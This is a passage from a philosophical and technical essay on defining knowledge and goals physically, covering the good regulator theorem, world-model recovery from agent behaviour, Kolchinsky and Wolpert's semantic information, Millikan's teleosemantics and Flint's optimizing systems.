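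A reader called Pattern didn't see much of a problem, because the ship was acquiring information, and if you acquire information and then die, knowledge may well be lost. Flint replied that he wanted a definition that did not depend on action, because a model of human psychology in his robot vacuum cleaner would worry him even if the machine never acted on it. He thought it natural to say that the ship had knowledge that was lost when it sank, but if knowledge exists only where action follows, the ship never had any.

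One could answer that knowledge is a disposition, which can exist without ever being exercised. A wine glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Likewise, the crew could have used the map to avoid rocks if the ship had survived. Flint anticipated this answer and asked Pattern to imagine that the crew is unknowingly sailing the ship into a storm that will *certainly* destroy it. He would still say that the ship is accumulating knowledge.

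This rejoinder works against a definition based on what is likely to happen, but not against one based on dispositions. A glass that is certain to melt in a furnace before anyone can drop it is still fragile until it melts, because it would break if someone dropped it. The relocation test already relies on hypothetical changes that nobody expects, such as a right turn becoming a left turn. We could therefore extend it by imagining the ship without the storm, giving the crew a reason to land, and then changing the coast.

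The difficulty is deciding which changes we may imagine. If we may add a program that interprets the recorder's images and steers by them, the recording kart will pass too. We could allow changes to the circumstances but not to the system itself, so we could remove the storm but not install a program. This gives the right answer for the ship while its crew is alive, but it fails for the map in an empty ship or a textbook on a shelf, because neither contains anything that could act.

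Charlie Steiner, in a comment on Flint's post, argued that we count a map as knowledge before we see anyone use it because we expect there to be agents around who can read maps. On this account, it doesn't matter that this particular ship will sink. Steiner thought one could try to predict whether a map is legible from the positions of its atoms, but that this would give odd results in unusual cases. To avoid them, one would have to model the map's surroundings in terms of the beliefs and goals of whoever might read it. Chris Leong similarly argued that whether any storage contains knowledge depends on which ways of interpreting it exist in its environment, including those of a person who tries one code after another.

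Steiner's explanation fits the textbook and the map better than the relocation test does, but to apply it the tester has to recognise potential readers. If she can do that only by recognising agents, unused knowledge depends on agency at least as much as used knowledge does.

### Information as a constraint

John Wentworth suggested another way to connect knowledge with action in a comment on Flint's post, one he had found useful for thinking about economic agents. We usually imagine that an agent first gets information and then chooses an action. Wentworth instead imagines that the agent chooses an action for every possible world, subject to constraints. One constraint is that the agent must do the same thing in any two worlds it can't distinguish.

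His example is a medieval smith who wants to treat iron differently depending on its composition. If he can't tell two kinds of iron apart, he has to treat them alike. Now suppose someone gives him a piece of paper whose symbols differ according to the iron's composition. If he can vary what he does according to the symbols, he can treat each kind of iron in its own way.

With two kinds of iron and two treatments, the smith without the paper has only two plans: always use the first treatment or always use the second. With the paper, he has four. If the kinds are equally common, and a batch yields ten ploughs with the right treatment and four with the wrong one, the paper raises his average from seven ploughs per batch to ten.

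We need a goal to say that the paper is worth three ploughs, but not to say that it makes two more plans available. These plans exist even if the smith wants to waste iron or goes to bed without using any of them. Not needing a goal is an advantage over Flint's test. The map aboard the ship makes different courses available to the crew for different coasts, even before anyone chooses a course. The recording kart's images make no new plans available to it, because nothing connects the disk to the wheels.

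Wentworth's model is close to the logicians' definition of knowledge in terms of possible worlds, but it considers what an agent can do in them. The model doesn't explain what an agent is or which differences an agent can respond to. For example, a smith with a good enough laboratory could vary his treatment of a rock according to its microscopic marks. The model doesn't need a goal, but it does need something that could have acted otherwise. For a deterministic machine, we would have to say which imagined changes to its program count as other plans it could have followed.

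### Must a good regulator contain a model?

Flint's requirements also depend on the claim that anything which exerts goal-directed influence over the future must accumulate knowledge. But the kart that bumps into walls gets round the track with hardly any knowledge. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can come from simple loops of perception and action.

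The best-known argument to the contrary is the good regulator theorem, whose conclusion is the title of Conant and Ashby's 1970 paper, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. They considered a regulator, such as an air traffic control tower, whose events R combine with events S in the rest of the system to determine an outcome Z. They defined successful regulation as minimizing the entropy of Z, which means making the outcome as predictable as possible.

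Suppose the weather outside a greenhouse is either cold or hot, and a controller can heat or cool the air inside. If the controller heats in cold weather and cools in hot weather, the greenhouse stays at 20°C and the entropy of the outcome is zero. If the controller sometimes cools in cold weather, the temperature varies and the entropy rises.

The proof generalises this. Suppose that, in the same weather, a regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another, with different outcomes. It could take one of them more often, making the outcomes more uneven in frequency and lowering their entropy, so it wasn't the best possible regulator. In the best regulators, therefore, all the actions taken in a given state of the system lead to the same outcome. We can keep one of these actions for each state and drop the rest. This leaves a mapping, a rule that assigns one action to each state, which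 Conant and Ashby call a model.

This is a very weak sense of "model". Suppose the greenhouse also has shutters that keep it at 20°C in any weather. A controller that always closes them is perfectly successful and needs no information about the weather, yet its rule still counts as a mapping from weather to action. A controller that chose at random between heating and closing the shutters in cold weather would be just as successful without following any mapping, which is why the theorem covers only the *simplest* of the best regulators. Conant and Ashby acknowledged this exception and called such regulators unnecessarily complex. The definition of success is weak too. A controller that kept the greenhouse at a steady 60°C and killed the plants would also succeed, because the temperature would have zero entropy.

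Wentworth, in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), called the title and summary of the original theorem's paper perhaps the most misleading he had ever seen on a mathematical paper. He wrote that the paper's claim is simply false if making a model means reconstructing a system's structure from information about it. A later post, *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, extends the result to outcomes that are partly random.

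Conant and Ashby do distinguish two ways a regulator can respond. It can respond to errors after they occur, or to the causes of errors before those causes have any effect. If a cow's blood cools, its brain makes the body produce more heat. But if you blow ice-cold air past the cow, its brain temperature rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin have detected the cold. The bumping kart responds only to errors, while the planning kart responds to their causes. A regulator that responds only to errors may well be good enough, but Conant and Ashby argue that it can never be perfect, because some error has to occur before it can respond.

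Control engineers have a stricter result, the internal model principle. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) explains that, under this principle, a controller that perfectly cancels a certain class of disturbances must contain a dynamical copy of whatever generates them. For example, to cancel a steady hum of unknown loudness, a controller must contain something that can oscillate at the same frequency. Such a copy is a model in a much more ordinary sense, but the result depends on assumptions about the system, and nobody has a complete equivalent for nonlinear systems in general.

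### A thermostat's beliefs

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves that every good regulator has a model, in the different sense that an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment. In the theorem, an agent and its environment affect each other in discrete steps, without randomness. The observer chooses a "good set" of joint states that the agent is supposed to stay within. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a group of joint states that the system never leaves once inside.

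Take a thermostat that is either on or off, in a room that can be at 19, 20 or 21 degrees. The room warms by one degree per step when the heating is on and cools by one degree when it is off. The thermostat switches off when it detects 21 degrees and on when it detects 19. Then the system goes round a cycle of four joint states for ever:

(on, 19) → (on, 20) → (off, 21) → (off, 20) → (on, 19).

To find the thermostat's "beliefs", we list the temperatures that occur with each of its states. When it is on, we interpret it as believing that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees, and when it is off, at 20 or 21. These beliefs are true as long as the system is in the cycle. They also change reasonably. If the thermostat is on and detects 21 degrees, it switches off, and its new belief allows for 21 degrees. Virgo and colleagues prove that a system is a good regulator, in their sense, if and only if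 it has such an interpretation. This holds even if the agent can't observe its whole environment.

The model may be trivial, however. A doorstop has only one state, so we can interpret it as permanently believing that the door is somewhere in the range where it will stay open. A detective's state, by contrast, changes in complicated ways as she examines clues and rules out suspects, and Virgo and colleagues expect her model to reflect what she really knows about the case. The theorem applies to both, so we can't use it to tell which regulators have knowledge in any interesting sense.

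The observer also has a larger role than Flint would like, because she decides where the agent ends, what it is trying to do, and which group of states explains its success. Virgo and colleagues don't expect the good set to be a physical property of the system, though they regard the patterns that make an interpretation possible as real. They suggest that one might remove the observer by studying every possible boundary and goal, or by giving priority to the states in which the system continues to exist.

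### Reading a world model from behaviour

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) study agents that can achieve many different goals. They prove that if an agent is general enough in this sense, an analyst can calculate a world model from its behaviour alone. A world model here is an estimate of the probability that each action, taken in each state, leads to each possible next state.

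Suppose a kart skids 30% of the time when it accelerates into a certain wet corner. An analyst gives it a choice of two goals: accelerate into the corner ten times and skid at most r times, or do so and skid more than r times. Each goal also includes a different first action, such as turning the headlights on for the first goal and off for the second, so the kart has to commit to one at the start. The second goal is more likely to succeed when r is 2, with a probability of about 0.62, and the first when r is 3, with a probability of about 0.65. If the kart always chooses the goal more likely to succeed, it will switch from the second to the first as r goes from 2 to 3, and the analyst can infer from this that it skids about three times in ten.

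The theorem relies on several assumptions. The environment has a finite number of states, any state can be reached from any other, the probabilities don't change and the agent can see the current state. The agent has at least two actions and doesn't choose between them at random. It must also be competent at goals that consist of up to n steps in sequence, including choices between such goals. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal with a certain probability, this agent must achieve it with at least 1 − δ times that probability, where δ is its failure rate. The error in the analyst's estimate of a probability P is then at most

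√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

For the wet corner, with P = 0.3 and a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 if n is 101, and about 0.007 if n is 10,001. Even an agent that usually fails must have an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals. But a competent agent may know almost nothing about rare events. If P is 0.001 and n is 101, the bound allows an error almost five times as large as P itself.

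The result doesn't hold for agents that consider only the next step. To pick the action most likely to cause a skid immediately, a kart has to know which action that is, but not how likely it is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that an analyst can learn nothing about the probabilities from the behaviour of even a perfect agent of this kind. Brooks's position therefore still holds for the bumping kart and for many simple creatures and machines.

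Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes two of the assumptions. First, the agent may choose at random, as long as its failure rate is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that tossed a coin between the analyst's two goals would do at least half as well as the best agent but reveal nothing. Second, the agent may be unable to see the current state. The result applies even to an agent for which all states look the same, because the goals in the proof concern the real states, and with unlimited time the agent can achieve them as well as possible by moving at random after its first choice. It only needs to know which goal is more likely to succeed, and it may achieve that goal without ever finding out that it has. Cifuentes notes that an agent needn't know the underlying world if its goals concern only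 what it observes, and that the result might also fail if slow success counted for less.

### Recoverable or stored?

An analyst may be able to recover information from an agent that the agent doesn't store in any usable form. A tide table doesn't include the moon, but a reader could use it to work out how long the moon takes to orbit the Earth. Similarly, an agent could in principle be an enormous list of responses to every goal and history. An analyst could calculate the chance of a skid from the list, even though no entry contained it and nothing in the agent used it.

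Richens and colleagues claim that the agent's policy, its complete rule for choosing actions, encodes a world model. They don't claim that the agent uses this model to plan, and they draw no conclusion about what the agent knows. Since the agent's internal workings determine its policy, they must contain the information in some form. But they could contain it the way raw experimental data contains facts about chemistry, which Flint distinguished from the way a textbook does. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use "world model" for many things, and that even a policy can be regarded as implicitly containing one.

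The theorem also concerns how the world works in general. In its original form, the agent can already see the current state, so it doesn't have to find out anything like the satellite's position. The theorem requires the agent to *contain* a model, not to accumulate one, so an agent that had the right policy from the beginning would qualify. It therefore supports Flint's hypothesis that power requires knowledge, at least for agents that can pursue many long-term goals, but it doesn't fully establish his requirement.

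Real agents are competent at some goals and fail at others, which violates the theorem's assumptions. Richens and colleagues tested this with agents in a randomly generated environment of 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but the recovered models had a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals. But the average error can be low even when the errors about particular events are large. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that if an agent isn't competent at the whole set of goals, one can construct a false model of the world in which the same behaviour would be competent, so one can't tell from the behaviour alone which model is true.

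Analysts who can look inside an agent may need fewer goals to recover its world model. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) recovers world models from an agent's Q-values, which are its estimates of the long-term reward from each action in each state. In one experiment, an agent learned to move the tip of a simulated two-jointed arm to just four targets, without being designed to build a model. The recovered models were accurate, and more successful agents had more accurate ones (the rank correlation between performance and model error was −0.98). The Q-values are at least stored in the agent, but the analyst still has to calculate the model from them.

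All of these methods start from the agent's goals. Richens and colleagues compare their result with two older kinds of inference. Planning works out what to do from a world model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning works out an agent's goal from its behaviour and a world model. Their method covers the remaining case, working out a world model from behaviour and a goal. A tester might see a kart steer left into the wall at a right turn. If she knows that it was racing, she can conclude that it was wrong about the turn, and if she knows that it was performing a stunt, she can conclude that it was right. If she knows only how it moved, she can't conclude either.

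## Can survival or natural selection supply the goals in physical terms?

Somebody else decides what a kart is for, but living things seem to have at least one goal that nobody gave them. A bird that finds no food in winter dies, and its atoms scatter into soil and air. Whether the bird is still there in spring is a physical fact. If continuing to exist can serve as the goal, knowledge might be whatever information helps a system survive.

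Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, turn this idea into a measure. They call any statistical correlation between two things syntactic information. Semantic information is the part of a system's correlation with its environment that the system needs, causally, in order to keep existing. The definition applies to rocks and hurricanes as well as birds, and it doesn't use the notion of an agent. The procedure is roughly this:

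1. Divide the world into a system and its environment, and choose a period of time.
2. Specify how likely each combination of their starting states is.
3. Let them evolve together, and calculate the system's viability at the end, which is a number for how well it has maintained its existence.
4. Return to the start and scramble the correlation between system and environment, without changing how common each state of either one is.
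5. Let them evolve again under the same laws, and compare the viability.

The *value of information* is the viability lost when we scramble all of the correlation:

ΔV = V(actual) − V(scrambled).

Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure viability as the negative of the system's entropy, because a living thing can stay alive in only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of its atoms. By one estimate they cite, the possible arrangements of the atoms in an *E. coli* bacterium outnumber the living ones by a factor of about 2^46,000,000. A system with high entropy could end up in almost any state, so it is very unlikely to end up in one of the few where it can survive.

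They compare rocks, hurricanes and birds. If we swap rocks between fields, they are no more likely to crumble within a year, so the value of information for a rock is very low. A hurricane needs a constant flow of energy from warm water, but if we swap hurricanes between patches of warm ocean, they will be in much the same condition an hour later. But if we move birds that have hidden food for the winter to random forests, they look for their food in the wrong places and are more likely to die within the year.

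### A bird with four hiding places

This example uses invented numbers to show how the measure works. A bird has hidden all its food at one of four equally likely sites and remembers which one. Its memory therefore has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of mutual information with the forest. The bird has the strength to dig at only one site, and it lives if it finds the food and dies otherwise. We treat all living birds as being in a single state, which has an entropy of 0, and a dead bird as being in any of 1,024 equally likely states of decay, which have an entropy of 10 bits.

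We can also scramble only part of the memory. Kolchinsky and Wolpert do this by coarse-graining the environment, so that the system can no longer tell some environmental states apart. Suppose two of the sites are near an oak and the other two are near a stream. If we remove the distinction between the oak sites, the bird remembers one of them at random whenever the food is at either. Doing the same for the stream sites leaves the bird with 1 bit.

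| What the memory still tracks | Information kept | Chance of survival | Viability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact site | 2 bits | 1 | 0 bits |
| Oak or stream | 1 bit | ½ | −6 bits |
| Nothing | 0 bits | ¼ | −8.3 bits |

In the last row, for example, the entropy is 0.8 bits for whether the bird is alive plus ¾ × 10 bits for the state of its remains, so the value of information is about 8.3 bits.

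The *amount of semantic information* is the smallest amount of correlation that leaves viability unchanged. Here it is the full 2 bits, because any blurring of the memory would kill some birds. But suppose the sites in each pair are so close together that a bird that goes to the oak can dig at both. Then the bird survives as long as it goes to the right pair, and we can scramble the distinction within each pair without reducing viability. The memory still carries 2 bits, but only 1 of them is semantic.

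The *semantic content* of a state is the set of probabilities it gives for the environment after we scramble everything that doesn't matter. In the version with close pairs, if a bird remembers the left-hand oak site, the semantic content of its state is only "the food is equally likely to be at each of the oak sites", although the memory specifies the left-hand one.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert built a similar computer model. Food lies in one of five places in a row, and an agent that starts in the middle knows which one. It has log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits of information about the food's location, but only about 1.37 bits are semantic, because the agent can immediately eat food in any of the three middle places and so doesn't need to distinguish between them. The value of the information is about 22.1 bits, or 9.5 times the 2.32 bits the agent has.

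They interpret this ratio as the benefit of information divided by the work needed to acquire it. The theoretical minimum work to acquire one bit at room temperature is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, though real animals use far more. If one bit identifies which of two places contains a hamburger with a million joules of energy, it saves a hungry system half a million joules on average.

### What the measure gets right, and a problem with crystals

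This measure meets several of the requirements that mutual information failed to meet. The data recorder's images don't help it keep existing, so none of the bits they contain are semantic. A bacterium can have semantic information about nearby nutrients without the nutrients having any about the bacterium. The tester also doesn't need to identify a sensor, a memory or a code inside the system, which is what Flint wanted for his container.

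The measure can also be negative, which Kolchinsky and Wolpert treat as misrepresentation. Suppose a mutant bacterium senses where food is and swims away from it. It has as much mutual information with the food as a normal bacterium, but scrambling this information would help it survive, so the information has negative value. A bacterium with both its sensor and its steering reversed would reach the food, and its information would have positive value. The measure can therefore distinguish a mistake from a reversed code, which mutual information alone cannot do.

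But some lifeless things also pass the test. Suppose there are equal numbers of dry and damp caves, with salt crystals in the dry ones and quartz in the damp ones, because salt would dissolve in the damp. A crystal's composition then carries 1 bit of information about its cave. If we swap the crystals at random, half the salt ends up in damp caves and dissolves, and the entropy rises. The crystals therefore have 1 bit of semantic information about the damp, though nobody would say salt knows its cave is dry.

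Kolchinsky and Wolpert have a second version of the measure that avoids this result. The version above concerns *stored* information, which the system has at the start. *Observed* semantic information depends on transfer entropy, which measures how much knowing the environment's present state improves a prediction of the system's next state when we already know the system's present state. The crystals have no observed semantic information, because once we know that a crystal is salt, we can predict that it will still be salt tomorrow, and learning that its cave is dry doesn't improve the prediction.

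This second version works for a bacterium that keeps checking the water around it. But it leaves out what the bird already remembers when winter begins, unless we extend the period back to the autumn, when the bird hid its food. To include memories formed before the period begins, we need the stored version, and then we need another reason to exclude the salt.

### Hungry foragers

Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, tested the idea on simulated foragers. A forager crosses a field in which food appears and decays at random. It burns fuel at a constant rate and dies when it runs out. It travels in a straight line until it senses food within a distance R, then turns towards the food and keeps going until it comes within a smaller distance r of food. Viability here is the forager's expected lifetime.

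Sowinski and colleagues scramble the forager's information by adding noise to its sensor. At noise level η, the forager's heading is off by a random angle of up to η × 180° either way. Each detection provides log₂(1/η) bits. If η is 1/8, for example, the error is at most 22.5° and each detection provides 3 bits.

A small error is almost harmless, because the forager still passes close enough to the food to eat it. It begins to miss food at the noise level η_c for which

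sin(πη_c) = r/R.

In the main simulations R was four times r, so the largest harmless error was about 14.5° either way. This gives a noise level of about 0.08, or about 3.6 bits per detection. Sowinski and colleagues simulated 10,000 lives at each of 200 noise levels. The foragers' lifetimes dropped sharply below the threshold and hardly increased with more information above it. The threshold was the same at different speeds and for four ways of searching, because it depends only on R and r.

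The 3.6-bit threshold is the information that keeps a forager close to its full lifetime, and someone has to decide how close is enough. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's definition of the amount of semantic information requires viability to be preserved exactly. A forager that sets off even slightly in the wrong direction travels further and uses more fuel, so preserving its viability exactly would take a perfect sensor, and specifying a direction perfectly takes infinitely many bits.

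The model has a more awkward consequence for defining knowledge this way. If food is plentiful, or the forager is fast enough, it finds enough food by accident to be practically immortal, even with a useless sensor. Its sensor then has no semantic information about where the food is, even if it works as well as before. But people with a full larder still know where the shops are.

### From models to chemistry

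Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues (2025), in *The Physics of Life*, argue that using semantic information is one of the most distinctive features of living things. They report that other researchers have found similar thresholds in networks of coupled oscillators and in Daisy-World, a model of a planet whose living things help regulate its climate. They also describe several experiments that could test the idea outside computer simulations.

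One experiment would use molecules that copy themselves with the help of light. Experimenters would put a mixture of them in a flow reactor and expose it to alternating periods of weak green light and strong orange light, which favour different molecules. Between periods, the mixture would have time to drift back towards equilibrium. If it drifts back at an intermediate rate, its composition retains a trace of the last kind of light. When one period helps to predict the next, this trace should make the molecules multiply faster, in proportion to the mutual information between successive periods.

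Another experiment would use electrodes to apply a changing voltage to a chemical garden, a mineral structure that grows in solution. The experimenters would slowly make the voltage pattern more complex and see whether the garden's internal activity became more complex as well. Bartlett and colleagues also suggest experimenting with synthetic cells and with tiny self-propelled particles that can acquire and process information.

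These experiments could show that simple chemical systems can carry information about their surroundings and benefit from it. The chemical garden experiment would need an extra step, because a garden might follow the voltage closely without lasting any longer as a result. The experimenters would have to scramble the connection between the voltage and the garden and check whether the garden then lasted less time.

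A theoretical result in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil, 2026) shows why this step matters. A controller senses one of two challenges and has to respond correctly. If the challenges are unpredictable and need different responses, and nothing else can influence the response, a successful controller must transmit some information. But the paper also constructs controllers that transmit information in exactly the same way and have opposite results. A thermostat that heats a cold room and cools a hot one gets as much information about the room as a thermostat that does the reverse.

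LuValle and colleagues also flipped single cells in one-dimensional cellular automata, which are relatives of the Game of Life, and followed the effects across the boundary between a chosen patch and its surroundings. A tester can use this method to measure how strongly each side influences the other without knowing what the patch is for. But to determine whether the influence is good for the patch, she still needs something like viability.

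### Goals from the past

The physicist Carlo Rovelli explored much the same idea as Kolchinsky and Wolpert in *Meaning and Intentionality = Information + Evolution* (2018). Correlations are everywhere in physics, and most of them don't matter to anyone. Rovelli calls a correlation meaningful if breaking it would make an organism less likely to survive. Evolution then explains why organisms have so many meaningful correlations, since organisms without them mostly died out.

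In Rovelli's proposal, evolution explains how meaningful information came about, but whether a correlation is meaningful depends on what would happen if we broke it now. Other philosophers make evolutionary history part of the definition. Ruth Millikan, in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), says that a heart's function is to pump blood because earlier hearts helped their owners survive and reproduce by pumping blood, which is why there are hearts today. Hearts also thump, but that isn't their function, because thumping didn't help their owners survive or reproduce.

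The usual example of a mental state with such a function is the one that makes a frog snap at small black spots. Frogs that snapped at these spots ate more flies and left more offspring. On a theory based on selection, the state means that there is a fly, or at least something to eat. A frog that snaps at a lead pellet thrown by an experimenter has made a mistake, because pellets didn't help its ancestors.

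Critics such as Jerry Fodor replied that the history doesn't determine what the state means. In the ponds where frogs evolved, nearly every small black moving thing was a fly, so a frog that snapped at small black things was usually snapping at flies too. We could say that selection favoured catching flies, or that it favoured snapping at small black things, in which case the frog is right about the pellet. Millikan answers by asking what the rest of the frog needed to benefit from the signal. Its stomach needed food, so snapping at something black helped the frog only if the thing was also food.

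Fred Dretske's later work gives learning a similar role to natural selection, as with the rat that learned to press a bar when it heard a tone. In a 1986 essay, he also discusses bacteria with tiny internal magnets. In the northern hemisphere, these magnets point them downwards, away from the oxygen-rich water near the surface that would kill them. If we move the bacteria to the southern hemisphere, their magnets lead them up towards the oxygen. One could say the magnets misrepresent where the safe water is, or that they correctly indicate magnetic north and the bacteria are just unlucky.

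Physics can describe a history of copying and selection, so these theories could in principle supply goals without an observer's purposes. But the tester would need to know that history. This is especially hard in the Game of Life, because different boards can lead to the same next board. Unless she kept a record, she can't always work out how a patch came about.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert have two reasons for leaving history out. Theories based on natural selection don't apply to systems that never underwent it, such as non-living things, primitive cells and organisms designed in a laboratory. They also want the meaning of a system's information to depend only on how the system and its environment behave from now on.

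### Swampman

In Donald Davidson's 1987 Swampman thought experiment, lightning destroys Davidson as he stands in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a nearby dead tree into an exact physical duplicate of him. The duplicate walks home, greets Davidson's friends and appears to carry on with his work.

Davidson thought Swampman, his duplicate, couldn't recognise his friends because it had never met them. Theories that require a history of selection or learning have an even stranger result, that Swampman at first has no beliefs at all, and so knows nothing, even about a tree in its path. Millikan accepts this. She says that her theory is about what beliefs in the real world are, not about our everyday concept of belief, and that an impossible coincidence is therefore no evidence against it.

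Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure would treat Swampman like anyone else when it comes to what he observes. As soon as he opens his eyes, he starts to acquire information about deep water and low branches, and he would be in danger if we scrambled it.

His memories are harder, because mutual information depends on a range of possible cases. Suppose the cases are all the ways Davidson's life might have gone, and the lightning copies him exactly in each. Then Swampman's memory of the house's location varies with its actual location, and can help him find shelter. But suppose the lightning produces people at random, and only happened to produce a copy of Davidson this time. Then Swampman's memories have no mutual information with the house, even though they are correct. Kolchinsky and Wolpert remove the past from their definition, but to apply it to Swampman's memories we have to choose a set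 of alternatives, and the natural way to choose them is to ask how he came about.

### Useless truths and useful errors

Kolchinsky and Wolpert want to know which information is meaningful to a system, and Millikan wants to know what makes a state about one thing rather than another. Neither approach was meant to define knowledge, but if we need physical goals to define it, we should check whether these goals lead to sensible judgements about who knows what.

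If a man counts 212 ceiling tiles at the dentist's, scrambling the number in his head won't change how long he lives, so the count contains no semantic information. A map on a sinking ship has none either, because the crew will drown whatever it shows. The information in a textbook doesn't help the paper survive, though it might over several decades if librarians throw out books full of mistakes. In that case, a chemistry book would have semantic information about chemistry because its contents can influence whether people keep it.

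Millikan can deal with the ceiling tiles more easily. A honeybee's dance tells other bees where to find nectar, and a bee can indicate a place that no bee has ever indicated before. Selection favoured the system that connects dances with places, and the new dance gets its meaning from that system. Similarly, evolution may have favoured the human ability to count and remember things, even though no ancestor benefited from knowing the number of tiles in this ceiling.

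Some knowledge harms its owner. A witness recognises a murderer, who notices and kills her. She would have been more likely to live if her memory of his face had been scrambled, so the information has a negative value. By Kolchinsky and Wolpert's standard, she would therefore be misrepresenting the murderer, even though she recognised him correctly. Theories based on selection avoid this result, because her ability to recognise faces worked exactly as it did when it helped her ancestors, and the harm came from the murderer's response.

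Evolution also favours useful mistakes. Suppose a small animal runs away whenever it hears a rustle, and only one rustle in twenty comes from a predator. Running away takes little energy and staying near a predator can be fatal, so the habit spreads. Millikan can say that the alarm means "predator", because alarms helped the animal's ancestors only when there was one. On that reading, nineteen alarms in twenty are false, even though the habit helps the animal survive.

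In Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure, the content of a state is the set of probabilities that go with it, so the same alarm instead means "there is a 5% chance of a predator", which is true. They also score individual cases. If a predator is nearby 1% of the time, a correct alarm scores log₂(0.05/0.01) ≈ +2.3 bits and a false one scores log₂(0.95/0.99) ≈ −0.06 bits, so the false alarm hardly counts as an error.

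Selection therefore gives us a better account of what makes a state false, but this isn't enough for knowledge. When the one rustle in twenty comes from a predator, the animal's alarm is true only by luck, like Smith's belief about Brown and Barcelona. We would still need to add a reliability condition.

Machines are the strongest counterexamples to the idea that survival is the goal. A guided missile uses detailed information about its target to hit it, and destroys itself in the process. Flint's computer, which has only enough power to send one message to a satellite, gains nothing by sending the message in the right direction. Some animals are counterexamples too. Pacific salmon die soon after they spawn, so finding the right stream doesn't help them survive.

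Kolchinsky and Wolpert regard viability as the minimal, universal part of nearly every goal, because almost any agent whose goals take time has to keep existing to achieve them. The missile also has to survive until it arrives, so over a short enough period we can find semantic information about obstacles in its path, but not about the target it is meant to hit.

Biologists can account for the salmon by measuring the growth of a lineage instead of the survival of an individual. Suppose a plant makes two kinds of seed, one that survives only wet years and one that survives only dry years. If wet and dry years are equally common and unpredictable, the lineage grows fastest in the long run by making half its seeds of each kind, and it loses half of them every year. If a chemical cue reveals which kind of year is coming, every seed can be the right kind and none need be lost. The cue carries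 1 bit, and the lineage gains one extra doubling per year. Bartlett and colleagues describe this *fitness value of information* as a special kind of semantic information.

A missile has no such lineage, but Millikan allows artefacts to get their functions from their makers. If the makers' intentions came from selection and learning, the missile's goal has a physical history too, though a long and indirect one. The same would be true of Flint's robot vacuum cleaner if it had a model of human psychology. By the viability measure, this model would count only if it helped the machine keep existing, for example by persuading people not to throw it away. That test is too narrow for Flint's purposes.

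### The choices that remain

To calculate semantic information, a scientist has to make at least four choices, and each of them can change the result for the bird with four hiding places:

- **The boundary.** If the system is the bird together with its hidden food, the memory no longer carries information about the *environment*, because the food is part of the system.
- **The timescale.** Over an hour no bird starves, and over a century every bird dies, so in both cases the memory makes no difference. For human beings, Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest timescales between about 100 milliseconds, the fastest reaction time, and about 100 years.
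- **The initial distribution.** If all the birds in our sample hide their food at the same site, there is no uncertainty about where it is, and the memory carries 0 bits.
- **The viability function.** Negative entropy rewards a bird for being in a predictable state, and a bird frozen solid is very predictable.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that a system can have low entropy without being able to maintain itself. They also acknowledge that low entropy doesn't show whether a system has kept its identity, since a rhinoceros and a human both have it. One alternative measure is the probability that the system is in a state where it can maintain itself, but nobody can list those states even for *E. coli*. Another is the system's distance from thermodynamic equilibrium, but a system that exchanges energy with several sources may have no equilibrium to measure from.

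Researchers don't agree on whether viability comes from the system or the scientist. Kolchinsky and Wolpert emphasise that the scientist chooses it, though they hope someone might eventually derive it from the system's dynamics. Sowinski and colleagues call it "endogenously defined", and Bartlett and colleagues say it emerges from the dynamics of the agent and its environment. Kolchinsky co-wrote all three papers. The team that built the foragers chose expected lifetime because it was an obvious thing to measure. They found that other percentiles of the lifetime distribution gave the same threshold, so the choice mattered little in that model.

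Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest making the other three choices less arbitrary by searching for the boundary, timescale and initial distribution that give the largest amount or value of semantic information. A physical system would then be an agent to the extent that it has a lot of semantic information. This would avoid the possible circularity in Flint's account, because it would define an agent in terms of information and persistence, neither of which would depend on agents.

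LuValle and colleagues leave open whether to maximise the value of information or its amount, and the choice could affect what counts as an agent. One system might depend for its life on a single bit, such as which of two places contains a hamburger, while another might need thousands of bits to gain a slight advantage. Maximising value may pick out the first system, and maximising amount may pick out the second. They also treat the boundary between agent and environment as part of the observer's description, and propose that future work should test whether results hold across all plausible boundaries.

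## Can goals and optimization be identified without an observer's choices?

A year before he began his series on knowledge, Flint proposed a much broader idea of a goal than survival. In *The ground of optimization* (2020), he defined an optimizing system as one that moves from a larger set of configurations, the basin of attraction, towards a small set of target configurations despite disturbances. He considers the whole closed system, including both the thing that changes and whatever changes it, so there is no need to identify an agent first.

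A ball in a valley meets this definition. We can put the ball anywhere in the valley, or push it back uphill as it rolls, and it will still end up at the bottom. If we reshape it into a cube, it won't.

Another of Flint's examples is a computer program that finds the square root of two. It starts with a guess x and repeatedly moves x a little way downhill on the curve (x² − 2)², which has a slope of 4x(x² − 2). With Flint's step size of 0.001, a guess of 1 becomes 1.004, and after many more steps the program settles on 1.41421. If we overwrite the guess with 5 while the program is running, it settles on the same answer. The program's basin doesn't include every number, though Flint says that the starting guess can be any number. If we overwrite the guess with −1, the program settles on *minus* the square root of two, and if we overwrite it with 100, the next guess is about −3,899 and later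 ones get further and further away.

A team of builders sealed in a chamber with food, materials and a blueprint also forms an optimizing system, because if someone takes down a wall, the builders put it back up. Billiard balls bouncing around a table don't qualify, because moving one of them changes where they come to rest. A bottle cap doesn't qualify either, because it keeps water in a bottle but can't bring back any that has escaped.

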